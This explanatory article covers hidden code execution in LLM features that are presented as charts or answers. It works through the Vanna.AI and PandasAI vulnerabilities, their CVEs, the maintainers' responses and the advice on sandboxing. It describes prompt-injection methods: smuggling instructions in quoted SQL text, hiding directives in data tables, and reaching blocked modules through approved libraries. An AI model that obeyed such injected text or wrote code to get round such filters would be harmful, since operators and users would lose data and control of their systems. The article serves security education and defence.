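# Hidden code execution in AI features sold as charts, formulas and formatting

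## How a text feature comes to run code

Hidden code execution is a security weakness in some products that use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A user asks for an answer, a chart, a total or a tidy layout and gets it, but out of sight the software has run the model's text as a computer program. The route from the model's output to running code is called a hidden execution path when it lies inside a feature that its makers present as only answering or displaying. Between 2023 and 2026, security researchers documented such paths in charting libraries, calculators, answer-checkers and spreadsheet tools. Anyone who can influence what the model writes may therefore be able to choose what the program runs.

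### Showing, parsing and running

A language model cannot run anything on its own. *Generative AI Models*, a guide for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), explains that a model takes in text and returns text, which may be prose, a table or program code. An ordinary program written by a developer sends the request to the model and determines what happens to the reply.

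A sales dashboard might have a box where the user types "revenue by month". The program puts those words into a longer set of instructions (the prompt) and sends it to the model. The program may display the reply as text. It may instead parse the reply for a few expected items, such as "bar chart, months along the bottom, revenue up the side", and pass them to a drawing routine that the developer wrote in advance. That kind of reply is a declarative specification, a structured description of a result that a fixed program draws without running generated code. Or the program may run the reply as code, because the developer asked the model for a short program that draws the chart.

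A chart can look the same to the user whether the software parses the model's reply or runs it as code. But if the reply isn't what the developer expected, a parser that finds something other than a chart type stops with an error, while an interpreter runs whatever instructions the reply contains.

In Python, the usual language for this sort of software, running a piece of text as code takes one line. The function `eval` computes a single expression. *Built-in functions*, in Python's official documentation, gives a harmless example in which x is 1 and evaluating the text `x+1` returns 2. The function `exec` runs whole statements. Given the text `total = 3 + 4`, it sets the variable `total` to 7 and returns nothing. Drawing a chart usually takes several statements, so a chart feature needs `exec`, while `eval` is enough for a calculator.

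Python's eval isn't really safer than exec, since an expression can call functions. The documentation for both warns that the function "executes arbitrary code". By default, the text also runs in the scope of the line that called it, with access to the program's own variables. A developer can restrict which built-in functions the text may use by name, but the documentation describes this as "not a security mechanism", because the code can still reach all of them.

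Those warnings are fairly new. In May 2024, DanielRuf (2024) complained in *New GitHub issue #118633 from DanielRuf* that the documentation had no warnings about unsafe uses of eval and exec. A blog post from the security company Snyk about code injection through generative AI had alerted him to the problem. Experienced programmers knew the danger long before that. But the current wording concerns "untrusted user-supplied input", and a developer could sincerely believe that this doesn't include a model's reply, because the user typed a question and the code was written by a model that the developer chose and instructed.

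The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its entry *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* says that because what a user types can control what the model generates, passing the output along unchecked is similar to giving users indirect access to additional functionality.

Some further vocabulary comes from general software security:

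| Term | Meaning | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | The point in a program where data has a dangerous effect | The line of the dashboard that hands the model's reply to exec |
| Taint analysis | Tracing whether untrusted data can reach a sink | Following "revenue by month" from the text box to that line |
| Sanitization | Filtering or rewriting generated code before it runs | Deleting an unneeded import line from the chart code |
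| Sandbox | An isolated environment that limits what running code can reach | The chart code can draw bars but cannot open a file |
| Remote code execution | An outsider's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine | A stranger gets the dashboard's server to compute 2 + 2 |
| CVE | The public identifier of a known vulnerability | CVE-2024-5565, for a flaw in the chart option of the Python library Vanna.AI |
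| CVSS | A score from 0 to 10 for a vulnerability's severity | A flaw that scores 7.5 counts as high |

Sanitization and sandboxing are easily confused. Sanitization tries to make text safe before it runs, which depends on the developer correctly guessing what harmful text looks like. A sandbox leaves the text unchanged and restricts what the program can do while it runs. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, includes a definition in which sandboxed code usually has no access to the file system or the network.

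The severity label for a CVSS score depends on the CVSS version. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores of 9.0 or above "critical" under versions 3 and 4, but version 2 had no critical band, so a 9.5 was labeled "high".

### Prompt injection and what the output reaches

Outsiders usually influence what the model writes through prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. This works because the developer's instructions and the user's words reach the model in the same form, as input. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), a report by the software security company JFrog, traces the weakness to the lack of a separate control channel. Even if a developer writes "respond only with chart code" at the top of the prompt, a later passage can override it.

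In direct prompt injection, the attacker types text straight into the prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text reaches the model through something it processes for an innocent user, such as a web page or an email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), pointing out that earlier work had assumed the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated their attacks on Bing's chat service, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Direct injection mostly threatens the service's operator, while indirect injection can also harm the user.

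Greshake and colleagues also argued that processing untrusted retrieved text is analogous to executing arbitrary code. In this analogy, the code is English and the computer is the model, which can only produce more text. The comparison becomes literal when a feature has a hidden execution path, because the feature passes the model's output to an interpreter, which runs it.

This is why JFrog divides prompt injection by consequence. An "isolated" injection affects a model with no link to any system that acts, so the damage is limited to generated text, which may be offensive, false or forbidden. An "integrated" injection affects a model whose output feeds command execution or decision-making, where the same trick can become remote code execution. The attacker's wording might be almost the same in both cases, since the consequence depends on the systems connected to the model, which the attacker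 did not build and the user cannot see.

The distinction is useful, but it is easy to apply the "isolated" label too widely. Code can run in a web page, so even a chatbot that only displays its replies in one may not be isolated. OWASP lists the case in which a model returns JavaScript or Markdown (a simple formatting notation) and the user's browser interprets it. To classify a feature that "just shows text", one has to know what software reads the text next and what that software does with it.

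These vulnerabilities are sometimes called LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, because an attacker can exploit them only through a language model. The attacker cannot call exec directly and has to get the model to write something that the program passes to it. Harm can also occur without an attacker. A model that misinterprets an ordinary request can write code that overwrites the wrong file, and the program may run that code without checking it.

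### What "non-agentic" means

An AI agent, in the current sense, is a system that takes actions, such as sending mail, editing files or placing orders. A non-agentic feature is one whose makers present it as returning text, a chart, a number or a layout, with no promise that it will take actions. Sellers seldom use the term "non-agentic", so readers nearly always have to infer it from product wording, such as a button for visualizing a table or a description with words like "answers" and "insights".

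Some cases are borderline. A product that advertises a "code interpreter" runs generated code, but not secretly. A tool that turns questions into database queries discloses that it runs queries, though perhaps not that it also runs Python to draw the results. Because a product may disclose only some of the ways it runs code, the label "hidden" has to apply to individual features rather than the whole product.

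OWASP made a related distinction in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the list covers models that serve as components inside an application, and a companion list covers models that act, with their own tools and memory. Most non-agentic features would fall under the first list. But a program may still run the output of a feature that is called both a "component" and "non-agentic", because the first term describes how the developer built the feature and the second describes what the user was led to expect.

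### Two risk categories and the gap between them

Two entries in OWASP's list are relevant to the chart feature. One is improper output handling, which OWASP's 2025 text defines as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before it passes to other components. OWASP's first example is output that goes directly into a system shell, or a function such as exec or eval, and results in remote code execution.

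Excessive agency concerns power that the developer granted. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. In its example, an assistant only needs to summarize a user's mail, but the developer picked an extension that can also send messages, so a malicious incoming email can trick the model into forwarding private information. The remedies are an extension that can only read mail, a login that permits only reading, or a requirement that a person press "send".

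The dashboard's chart feature belongs under improper output handling, because the model only returned text, which the program ran without adequate scrutiny. There is also a case for classing it as excessive agency, since a Python interpreter is about as broad a tool as a model can be given, and OWASP's advice to replace open-ended extensions with narrow ones would be a sound remedy. But a review for excessive agency is less useful for finding the problem, because it starts from the extensions the model may call, and the chart feature has none.

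A review could then miss the feature altogether. Someone checking for excessive agency would find no tools and move on. Someone checking output handling would be looking for text that reaches a web page, and would also move on after seeing that this feature produces a picture. Both would have read the product description correctly, but it gives them no reason to look for the call to exec that turns the model's text into the picture.

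Academic classifications also separate the two categories, though not perfectly. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, matches improper output handling to "output-to-execution vulnerabilities" and excessive agency to unauthorized action and privilege escalation. But it lists the standard catalogue number for code injection under prompt injection, not output handling, so two careful reviewers could file the same chart flaw in different places.

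Attention has moved towards agents. In OWASP's 2026 list, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, while improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, the largest drop of any entry. According to Invicti, OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote of practitioners and one-quarter on records of real incidents, and the output-handling entry grew in scope even as its rank fell. OWASP's announcement (2026) quoted the list's founder, Steve Wilson, on a shift from models that generate content to agents that act autonomously. That may well be the right priority across the industry, but a team whose product only draws charts can learn little about its own risk from the tenth-place ranking.

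### Where the output can run

The most obvious place for the code to run is the operator's server. There, it may be able to access whatever the application can, which often includes database passwords and other customers' records.

The call to exec may also be in a library that the application uses. A developer who wants charts installs a package, calls one function and gets a figure back. Vanna.AI, for instance, works inside notebooks, web applications and Slack bots whose developers never need to write exec themselves. The library runs on the same machine as the application, so this is not strictly a separate location. But the developer may not know about the execution, because searching the application's own source for exec will find nothing.

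A model's output can also run as code in the user's own program. A browser can run JavaScript that a model wrote, and an attacker who controls that script has the same access as the person viewing the page. According to Invicti, the 2026 OWASP entry now also covers terminals and code editors that interpret control sequences hidden in text, and display software that automatically fetches outside resources named in a model's output. A sandbox on the server doesn't help in these cases, because the server only passes along text.

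### Why developers generate code at all

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* says "Never auto-execute LLM output". Developers who do it anyway have practical reasons.

A language model writes its reply by predicting which characters or words are likely to come next, so any total it writes directly is also a prediction. Early models often got long sums wrong. Newer ones are far better, but an interpreter gives the same answer every time it computes a formula, and a person can check the formula. It therefore made sense to ask the model for an expression and have Python calculate it, and eval was the shortest way to code that.

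The reasons for using code are stronger for charts, because users ask for combinations nobody planned for and each question produces a table with different columns. In the Vanna.AI code that JFrog examined, the prompt for a chart contained the user's question, the database query and the names and types of the resulting columns, with an instruction to reply only in Python. The model wrote drawing code without reading the data, which the program supplied when it ran the code. Unlike plain text, a declarative specification can also work this way, by naming the columns to plot, but only for the kinds of chart that the fixed program already knows how to draw.

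## The Vanna.AI chart option that ran generated Python

Vanna.AI is an open-source Python library for questioning a database in ordinary language. An older copy of its project page, titled *Vanna*, describes it as a framework "for SQL generation and related functionality". SQL is the language used to query most databases, and the related functionality included drawing a chart of the result. In 2024, researchers at JFrog and, separately, Tong Liu found that the library drew its charts by asking a model for Python code and running the code it returned.

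The makers told developers on the same page that the generated SQL queries "can be set up to automatically run on your database". Another early copy of the page, *Vanna.AI*, is titled "Personalized AI SQL Agent", so the product as a whole was never purely non-agentic. But both pages advertise SQL rather than generated Python, so the chart option still counts as a hidden execution path.

### From a question to a chart

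In Vanna's original 0.x versions, a developer passes a user's question to a function called `ask`. The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection Flaw* (2024) gives a harmless example: "What are the top 10 customers by sales?" Vanna sends the question to a language model and asks for SQL. The model returns a query that totals each customer's purchases, sorts the totals and keeps the largest ten. Vanna runs the query, and the database returns a small table of names and amounts.

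Vanna then calls the model a second time for code to chart the table with Plotly, a Python charting library. The model might return a single line, `fig = px.bar(df, x="customer", y="sales")`, where `px` is Plotly, `df` is the table and `fig` is the finished chart. Vanna passes the line to `exec` and then retrieves whatever the code stored in `fig`.

The maintainer later published the sequence of functions in the library's *Hardening Guide*. For the example question, the main steps are:

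| Function | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| `generate_sql` | The question | A query for the ten largest customers |
| `run_sql` | The query | A table of ten names and amounts |
| `generate_plotly_code` | The question, the query and the column types | Python code for a bar chart |
| `get_plotly_figure` | The Python code and the table | The finished chart, once `exec` has run the code |

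From its name, `get_plotly_figure` appears to fetch a figure, and the only function with "run" in its name runs SQL. Between the first two functions, the library's built-in web app checks the SQL with `is_sql_valid`, which developers can replace with a stricter check of their own. The maintainer's list has no equivalent check between the last two functions, where the Python passes from the model to the interpreter.

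Two details in the code that JFrog published could have made it look safer than it was to someone who read it quickly. Vanna gave `exec` a short dictionary containing the table and two Plotly shorthands, which looks like a list of the only things the chart code may use. But Vanna also passed in the global names of its own module, so the dictionary gave the code data but did not restrict it. Vanna also sent the generated code through a function with "sanitize" in its name before returning it, but the researchers' test code went through that function and still ran.

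The chart steps in `ask` depended on the `visualize` option, which was on by default, so a developer who called `ask` with only a question also triggered the generation and execution of Python code. The official description of the flaw, reproduced in NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail*, notes this and calls the setting "default behavior". Turning the option off would have prevented this in applications that relied on `ask`, but probably not in the built-in web app, which, judging by the maintainer's list, called the steps one at a time.

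### Why the user's words reached the second prompt

Vanna had a sensible reason to include the user's question in the chart request. The column types show only that the table has one column of text and one of numbers, not whether the user wants a ranking, a share of the total or a comparison with last year. The SQL also helps because it shows how the database produced the numbers, such as that the rows are already sorted and that "sales" is a sum.

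Vanna arranged the prompt less sensibly. Chat models usually accept a system message for the developer's standing instructions and a user message for the user's request. In the code that JFrog examined, Vanna put the question, the query and the column types in the system message, and its own request for Plotly code in the user message. An untrusted user's words were therefore in the message that models are generally trained to give more authority. JFrog's researchers did not measure whether this made the attack easier, but it is very unlikely to have made it harder.

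The SQL step made the attack harder. The researchers first tried a question that told the model to ignore its instructions. The model complied and wrote a chatty reply, which Vanna tried to run as SQL. The database rejected it with a syntax error, and the process stopped before the chart step. An attacker's question would reach the chart step only if the first model call returned a query that the database accepted.

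But a valid query can contain ordinary prose. A query for customers in one city might include the condition `city = 'York'`. The database treats anything between the quotation marks as data, so the quoted text can be a whole sentence as long as the quotation marks close. Vanna then copied the query, including the quoted text, into the second prompt. A language model has no firm rule that quoted words are only data, so it could treat that sentence as an instruction.

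A stricter SQL check would not necessarily have caught this. If Vanna had accepted only read-only queries, a query that returns a harmless piece of text would still have passed, because it does not harm the database. The check would not have covered the query's effect on the next prompt.

The instruction to reply only in Python gave little protection either. JFrog's researchers got the model to put a line of their own above the ordinary chart code, so the reply was still Python in the requested form. Their demonstration only listed the files in the current directory, but `exec` would have run other Python too.

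### Two discoveries and two identifiers

When the researchers saw a language model connected to a database, they expected SQL injection, a well-known attack in which a user's text changes the query that a program sends. They wrote that the chart feature "surprised" them. Even these specialists started with the SQL execution that the product advertised, and found the chart feature's Python execution while reading the surrounding code.

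JFrog's finding became CVE-2024-5565, which appeared on 31 May 2024. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 8.1 (high) and classes it as code injection. JFrog published its technical account on 27 June. Liu had reported the same weakness through Huntr, a platform that handles rewards for finding software flaws, and his report became CVE-2024-5826. Snyk's *Code Injection Affecting vanna package, versions [0,]* (2024) also gives 27 June as its disclosure date and credits Liu under his username, lyutoon.

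The two identifiers concern the same call to `exec`, but their descriptions emphasize different causes. The text for CVE-2024-5565 focuses on an attacker altering the prompt. The text for CVE-2024-5826, in Vulners' *CVE-2024-5826 Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection in vanna-ai/vanna*, gives the root cause as "the lack of a sandbox when executing LLM-generated code". The second description, Liu's, is more useful to a developer, because nobody can guarantee what a model will write after reading a stranger's text, but the developer decides whether and where the code runs.

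Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53630 · Pypi · Vanna* (2026) breaks down the 8.1 score. An attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs no special privileges or action by a victim, and can seriously damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. Only the high attack complexity lowers the score. If the complexity were low and everything else unchanged, the CVSS formula would give 9.8, which is critical. The entry doesn't explain the complexity rating, but a plausible reason is that the attacker has to get a model to produce the malicious code, which may not work every time. If so, the difference between "high" and "critical" depended partly on which model the developer had connected.

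CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed CVE-2024-5565 within two hours of publication. According to GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, the agency noted that a proof of concept existed, judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack, and rated its technical impact as total. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024), an entry in another public database, shows that the estimated chance of someone exploiting the flaw within 30 days fell from about 5% to about 4% in July 2025. None of these entries reports a real victim. The evidence comes from researchers who made the attack work on their own copy of the software.

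### The hardening guide

Snyk's entry lists no fixed version. The maintainer's response, as JFrog reports it, was to add the *Hardening Guide* to the documentation.

Much of the guide covers ordinary precautions. The maintainer tells developers to build a login system, because the ready-made front ends have none. The maintainer also advises limiting the database account's permissions, to read-only for most analysis, because the model can generate any SQL. The guide also acknowledges that the chart function, `generate_plotly_code`, can produce arbitrary Python. Developers can run that code in a sandbox if they expose the function to end users, or replace the function with one that returns an empty string.

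The maintainer defended the default settings as a way to get "a personal copilot/POC up and running quickly" (a POC is a proof of concept, or trial version). The argument is fairly strong for that use. If only the laptop's owner types questions, an attack through the question gains them nothing, because they can already run any Python on the machine. A sandbox would add work to a first trial, and many people would give up before seeing a chart. The company's later *Why We Built Vanna 2.0* similarly describes the original as "optimized for GPT-4 and single-user demos".

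People did not keep Vanna to single-user demos. It supported web applications and Slack bots, which let several people use the same installation. The company's *Why We Built Vanna 2.0* also says that every enterprise customer asked how to make the product work for multiple users with different permissions. That account dates from after the disclosure, so it doesn't establish what the maintainer knew when choosing the defaults, but it does suggest that moving from a personal trial to a shared service was normal. The code execution carried over to the shared service unless the developer found the guide and acted on it.

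As worded, the warning applies to developers who expose `generate_plotly_code` to end users. A developer whose application only calls `ask` may never have typed that name and could reasonably conclude that the warning doesn't apply to them. The maintainer states in a list of steps that the last function runs the Plotly code, which would correct the mistake, but the list covers the built-in web app. The guide also doesn't mention that `visualize` can be turned off.

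Changing the default would have reached more people than a guide. Vanna could have left `visualize` off by default, or used fixed charts until a developer asked for generated ones. Either way, personal users would have had to change one extra setting. With a guide, personal users do nothing, but developers of shared services, who have the most to lose, have to discover the problem first.

The guide's empty-string remedy shows that Vanna 0.x could already draw charts without generated code. An empty string gives `exec` nothing to run, so the code finds no chart named `fig` and falls back on what the maintainer calls "deterministic defaults", which are fixed rules in the library that draw a chart without the model.

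This weakens the case that the feature had to run the model's Python. The customer question produces a column of names and a column of amounts, and a fixed rule can turn such a table into a bar chart. Yet the maintainer writes that arbitrary Python "may be necessary for chart creation", and that could be true of less routine requests, such as two measures on different scales or a line marking a sales target. The guide doesn't describe which charts the defaults can draw or how often users would have found them good enough. It does show that the library could have tried the fixed rules first and used generated code only for the remaining requests. Version 0.x instead used the fixed rules only when the generated code produced no chart.

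### How version 2.0 draws charts

In November 2025 the company released Vanna 2.0, which turned the product into a framework for building agents. The release notes, *Vanna 2.0.0*, call it a "Complete Rewrite for Agentic Models". The model now chooses from tools that the developer has registered and fills in their arguments, instead of writing a script for the library to run. According to *How Vanna 2.0 Works*, the framework checks the user's permissions and validates the arguments before any tool runs.

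For charts, the standard tool is `VisualizeDataTool`. The documentation page *Built-in Tools* lists its arguments as a file name, a chart type, the columns for the two axes and a title. For the customer question, the model would first use the SQL tool, which can save its results as a data file. It would then give the chart tool that file's name, the type "bar", the two columns and a title. The result is declarative, and *Custom Charts* describes it as a specification for Plotly or for Vega-Lite, a format for describing charts. If an injected instruction reached the model at this point, the chart tool might draw the wrong columns or show a misleading title, but it has no argument for a Python program.

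Both *Built-in Tools* and *Custom Charts* begin with a notice that a language model generated them as placeholders, that they may be inaccurate, and that readers should consult the source code. *How Vanna 2.0 Works* has no such notice and describes the same system of validated arguments, though it doesn't go into the chart tool. The documentation as a whole indicates that the standard chart tool in 2.0 runs no generated Python, but teams that depend on this should confirm it in the code of their installed version.

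The product can still run Python through separate tools. *Built-in Tools* lists one that runs Python files and another that installs packages, and advises restricting the first to administrators and the second to trusted users. The company's sample setup, *Chat with your SQLite database using Anthropic*, registers the chart tool for both administrators and ordinary users but includes neither Python tool, so a developer who follows it has to add the Python runner explicitly.

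It is less certain whether that runner has a proper sandbox. *Built-in Tools* says it does, and so does *Vanna 2.0+*, a copy of the project page from before the release. But the roadmap in *Why We Built Vanna 2.0* lists Python sandboxes as part of a future marketplace of tools. The company may have meant a stronger sandbox for paying customers. Until a developer has checked, it is safer to assume that the Python tool can access everything the application can.

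The change of label is a little misleading. Version 0.x was described mainly as a way to turn questions into SQL, but its chart option ran Python without notice. Version 2.0 is described as an agent framework, which sounds riskier, though its documented chart tool does less. Its tools are also in a list, which makes it easier to review for excessive agency.

### The legacy adapter and the archived code

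Developers with existing 0.x applications could move to the new version without rewriting them. The company supplied `LegacyVannaAdapter`, which wraps the old Vanna object so that the new agent can use it. According to the *Migration Guide*, the adapter offers the old `run_sql` function to the agent as a tool, makes the old training data searchable, and adds tools for saving and finding past successes. The guide's list of what the adapter passes on includes no function for generating or running chart code.

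Going by that list, a question sent to the new agent can't reach the old `exec` call through the adapter. But the old object is still in the program. The *Migration Guide* has developers wrap a working 0.x object, and it includes no step that removes or disables the object's other functions. If another part of the application, such as a scheduled report or an older Slack bot, still calls `ask` directly, that call would presumably still take the chart path. A team that has migrated would therefore still need to search for direct calls.

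On 29 March 2026 the owner archived the project's GitHub repository. The project page, *Vanna 2.0*, is still readable, but nobody can submit changes there. The Python Package Index, from which most developers install Python libraries, still offers version 2.0.2 on a page also called *Vanna 2.0*. Developers can therefore still install the library, but they can't expect a fix from the original repository.

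Vulnerability lists still include the flaw. On 29 June 2026, three months after the project was archived, Positive Technologies listed it again under a new Python advisory number, PYSEC-2026-561, with the same description and the same score of 8.1. Snyk's older entry covers every version from 0 upwards, which would include 2.0, although Snyk published the entry more than a year before that version existed. A team that gets an alert from such a list has to check whether anything in its application still calls the 0.x chart functions, because the version number alone doesn't show whether the application is affected.

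## PandasAI and the attempt to filter generated code

PandasAI is an open-source Python library that answers questions about tables of data. Like Vanna.AI's chart option, it uses a model to write Python code and then runs that code. But its maintainers, at Sinaptik AI, recognized early that the generated code could be dangerous. They spent nearly two years trying to filter it before it ran, though researchers kept getting past the filters.

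### From a question to a sentence

PandasAI is named after pandas, the usual Python package for working with tables, which pandas calls dataframes. The reference pages for an early 0.x version include the library's source code and a harmless example. In the example, a user has a table of ten countries with their GDP and happiness scores, and asks, "Which are the 5 happiest countries?"

The library sends the model that question, the number of rows and columns, and the first five rows, which it anonymizes by default. The model writes a few lines of Python that sort the table by happiness and keep the top five. The library deletes any lines it classifies as unsafe and runs the rest with `exec` inside the developer's program, with access to the full table. By default, it then sends the result back to the model to be phrased as a sentence.

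A developer can turn on options that display the generated code, but they are off by default. The user normally sees only the question and the answer.

Generating code makes sense here because code can rank all fifty thousand rows of a table when the model has seen only five. It also keeps most of the data away from the company that hosts the model.

The early PandasAI source filters generated code in two ways. The function `clean_code` deletes import lines, which load other libraries, unless the library is on an allowlist. PandasAI also gives `exec` a short list of permitted built-in functions. This was more protection than Vanna had, but restricting built-ins doesn't make `exec` secure.

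The import filter didn't check all the code that reached `exec`. When the generated code failed, the library sent the error back to the model to get a corrected version, up to three attempts in all. In the published source, the library passes the corrected code to `exec` without running `clean_code` again.

### From chatting with data to an "Agent"

The early reference pages describe PandasAI as a wrapper around a language model "to make dataframes conversational". By 2024 the library offered several interfaces. According to PandasAI's *getting started*, a `SmartDataframe` answers a single query, while an `Agent` can hold a conversation over several turns. PandasAI's version 2 introduction tells new users to start with the `Agent` class.

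In PandasAI, "agent" mostly means that the software keeps track of the conversation. In an example from the version 3 documentation for the *Agent* class, the user asks for the top five countries by sales and then, "And which one has the most deals?" The class can answer the second question because it has stored the first. The example doesn't involve sending, buying or changing anything, so the feature is still close to non-agentic despite its name.

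PandasAI's makers disclosed the execution to developers. The early class description says that Python code runs on the actual data, and the version 2 introduction explains that the library translates questions into Python and SQL. The execution is hidden mainly from people who use a finished application. If a company puts PandasAI behind a box labeled "Ask about your sales", its staff have no reason to read the library's documentation.

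### The first reports and the allowlist

An outside researcher publicly reported the weakness on 29 April 2023, according to the timeline in NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*. Two CVEs followed that year. *PYSEC-2026-1757* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes CVE-2023-39660 as a way to run code through a crafted request to the prompt function and lists version 0.8.1 as the fix.

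The other, CVE-2023-39661, concerns a function called `_is_jailbreak`. Judging by its name, the function was a defense meant to catch attempts to escape the restrictions. The entry is too brief to show whether it failed to stop hostile code or ran it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-447* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.8.1 and earlier, but Tenable's *CVE-2023-39661* (2023), which rates the flaw critical, lists 0.9.1 and earlier, so the two databases disagree about whether version 0.9.0 is vulnerable.

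By version 2, PandasAI's allowlist had its own documentation page, *custom whitelisted dependencies*. It lists seven modules that generated code may use: pandas, numpy, matplotlib, seaborn, datetime, json and base64. The page describes them as "sandboxed for security reasons", but PandasAI only sanitized the code and still ran it in the same process as the application. A developer who read "sandboxed" could easily have believed that the code ran somewhere isolated. The page does warn that adding other libraries makes arbitrary code execution possible.

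### Instructions inside the table

In January 2024 researchers reported a PandasAI flaw that an attacker could exploit through a table, without asking a malicious question. It involved `GenerateSDFPipeline`, a component for making synthetic dataframes, which are tables of invented data. As OSV's *PYSEC-2026-446* (2026) describes CVE-2024-23752, an attacker could prepare a table containing an English description of Python code. The model generated the code from that description, and a component called `SDFCodeExecutor` ran it. The flaw affected versions through 1.5.17 and had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

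This was indirect prompt injection, unlike JFrog's attack on Vanna. Tables come from customers, suppliers and public websites, and few people would check a spreadsheet for instructions to a language model.

NVD's *CVE-2024-23752 Detail* notes that the vendor had already tried to restrict code execution after the earlier CVE. The maintainers had put their filters on the question-answering route, but the synthetic-data route executed code without them. According to Wiz's *CVE-2024-23752*, that route's executor ran Python directly, without any security controls.

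### What NVIDIA found

NVIDIA's AI red team, which tests the company's own systems by attacking them, came across PandasAI during a routine review of an internal analytics tool. In that tool, a prompt checked whether an employee's question was on an allowed topic, another step extracted the data and the type of plot the employee wanted, and PandasAI then had a model write the code. The team got its text through all of these steps and past PandasAI's own filters, and achieved remote code execution.

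The filters failed largely because libraries depend on other libraries. A charting library has to read fonts and save pictures, so it loads other code that can work with files. In Python, code that can use a library can often also use whatever that library has loaded. A filter that checks only the names of imported libraries would therefore allow code that reaches file functions through an approved charting library. NVIDIA found that generated code could call functions from unapproved libraries through approved ones.

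The text that the filter checked also didn't always show what the program would do, because which function Python code calls can depend on values set while it runs.

The team reported its findings to the maintainers on 27 June 2024, the same day that JFrog published its account of Vanna. The maintainers released their first mitigations on 16 July. In October, NVIDIA brought in the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and vendors disclose software flaws. On 20 November, PandasAI confirmed through CERT/CC that it had dealt with the original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent an updated demonstration that still bypassed the mitigations.

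The maintainers added a "security agent" in version 2.2.9, according to Safety's *Pandasai*, a copy of the release notes kept by a company that tracks vulnerable Python packages. NVIDIA describes such an agent as using a language model to judge whether code is safe, and considers it open to bypasses too. An attacker may have influenced the code being checked, so the checking model could make the same kind of mistake as the model that wrote it.

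Safety lists a change in version 2.2.15 to stop PandasAI's keyword filter from treating harmless phrases such as "through osmosis" as malicious. The filter probably flagged that phrase because "osmosis" begins with "os", the name of Python's operating system module. An ordinary biology question could therefore have triggered the filter, while NVIDIA's researchers could avoid it because they knew what it checked for.

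Version 2.4.0 restricted the approved libraries to specific functions to stop one library from exposing another. This wasn't enough, as CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) lists version 2.4.3 and earlier as affected.

### Three settings and an optional sandbox

That note and the identifier CVE-2024-12366 appeared on 11 February 2025, seven and a half months after NVIDIA's report and more than 21 months after the first public report. The reporters included Kai Greshake, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection.

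A CERT Coordination Center note describes a new security setting with three values. "Standard" is the default, "Advanced" is for stricter requirements, and "None" turns the security features off, which the note advises against. The setting let developers choose how much filtering to apply, but it did not move the generated code out of the application's process.

The vulnerability databases differ on whether this counted as a fix. GitLab lists all versions up to 2.4.2 as affected, with no solution available. Safety's *pandasai* entry lists only versions below 2.4.2. The CERT/CC note includes 2.4.3. The disagreement is understandable, because no release separated safe versions from unsafe ones, and a developer's risk depended partly on a configuration choice.

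The maintainers' other response changed where the code runs. ArslanSaleem (2025), in *feat(sandbox): adding docker sandbox*, proposed running generated code in a Docker container, a common way to isolate a program from the rest of a machine. A maintainer asked for the container to have no internet connection, and ArslanSaleem made that change. The project accepted the proposal into its version 3 branch on 28 January 2025.

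One reviewer noticed that the function for running SQL still ran outside the container, and asked how to stop queries that alter or delete data. A maintainer replied, "Aren't we already checking for that?" Safety's copy of the notes for a later beta lists a check for malicious queries. In March 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4997* (2026) reported a flaw in the function that decides whether a query is safe. A few days later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-30273* (2026) reported SQL injection in the function that runs the queries. If version 3.0.0 still runs SQL outside the container, a developer who turns on the sandbox still depends on a filter to protect the database.

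### Version 3 without the code checks

PandasAI 3.0.0 came out on 7 October 2025, according to Snyk. Five months later, Eric-b (2026) reported in *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)* that this version had removed the old checks on generated code. According to the submission, the maintainers were moving to the Docker sandbox but never made it the default. The vulnerability database VulDB accepted the report on 27 March 2026, and the flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-4998.

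YLChen-007's *Remote Code Execution via Default Insecure exec() in CodeExecutor* quotes code from PandasAI's main branch in which the `Agent` class takes an optional sandbox that defaults to `None`. If the developer doesn't supply one, the library passes the generated code to `exec` with all of Python's built-in functions available. The early 0.x version limited which built-in functions the code could use.

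The first `Agent` example in PandasAI's documentation passes in only a table, with no sandbox. Instructions for the sandbox come later, and to use it developers have to install another package, have Docker running, start the sandbox, pass it to the agent and stop it afterwards. PandasAI's *Privacy & Security* states that the library executes Python written by language models. It "strongly" recommends the sandbox for public-facing applications, untrusted input, production systems, sensitive data and services shared by several customers, which covers most commercial uses.

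The maintainers had earlier warnings about this call. In March 2025, during the version 3 betas, *Fix python.lang.security.audit.exec-detected.exec-detected* (kira-offgrid, 2025) proposed removing `exec` from the file that CVE-2026-4998 later named. Its title comes from a rule in an automated code scanner. The proposal wasn't usable because it deleted working code without replacing it. In April, a second proposal from kira-offgrid kept the execution but blocked four of the most dangerous built-in functions. An automated reviewer suggested a list of permitted functions instead, and the proposal was still open in May. Neither proposal would have isolated the generated code, but they show that an ordinary scanner could find the problem a year before the CVE.

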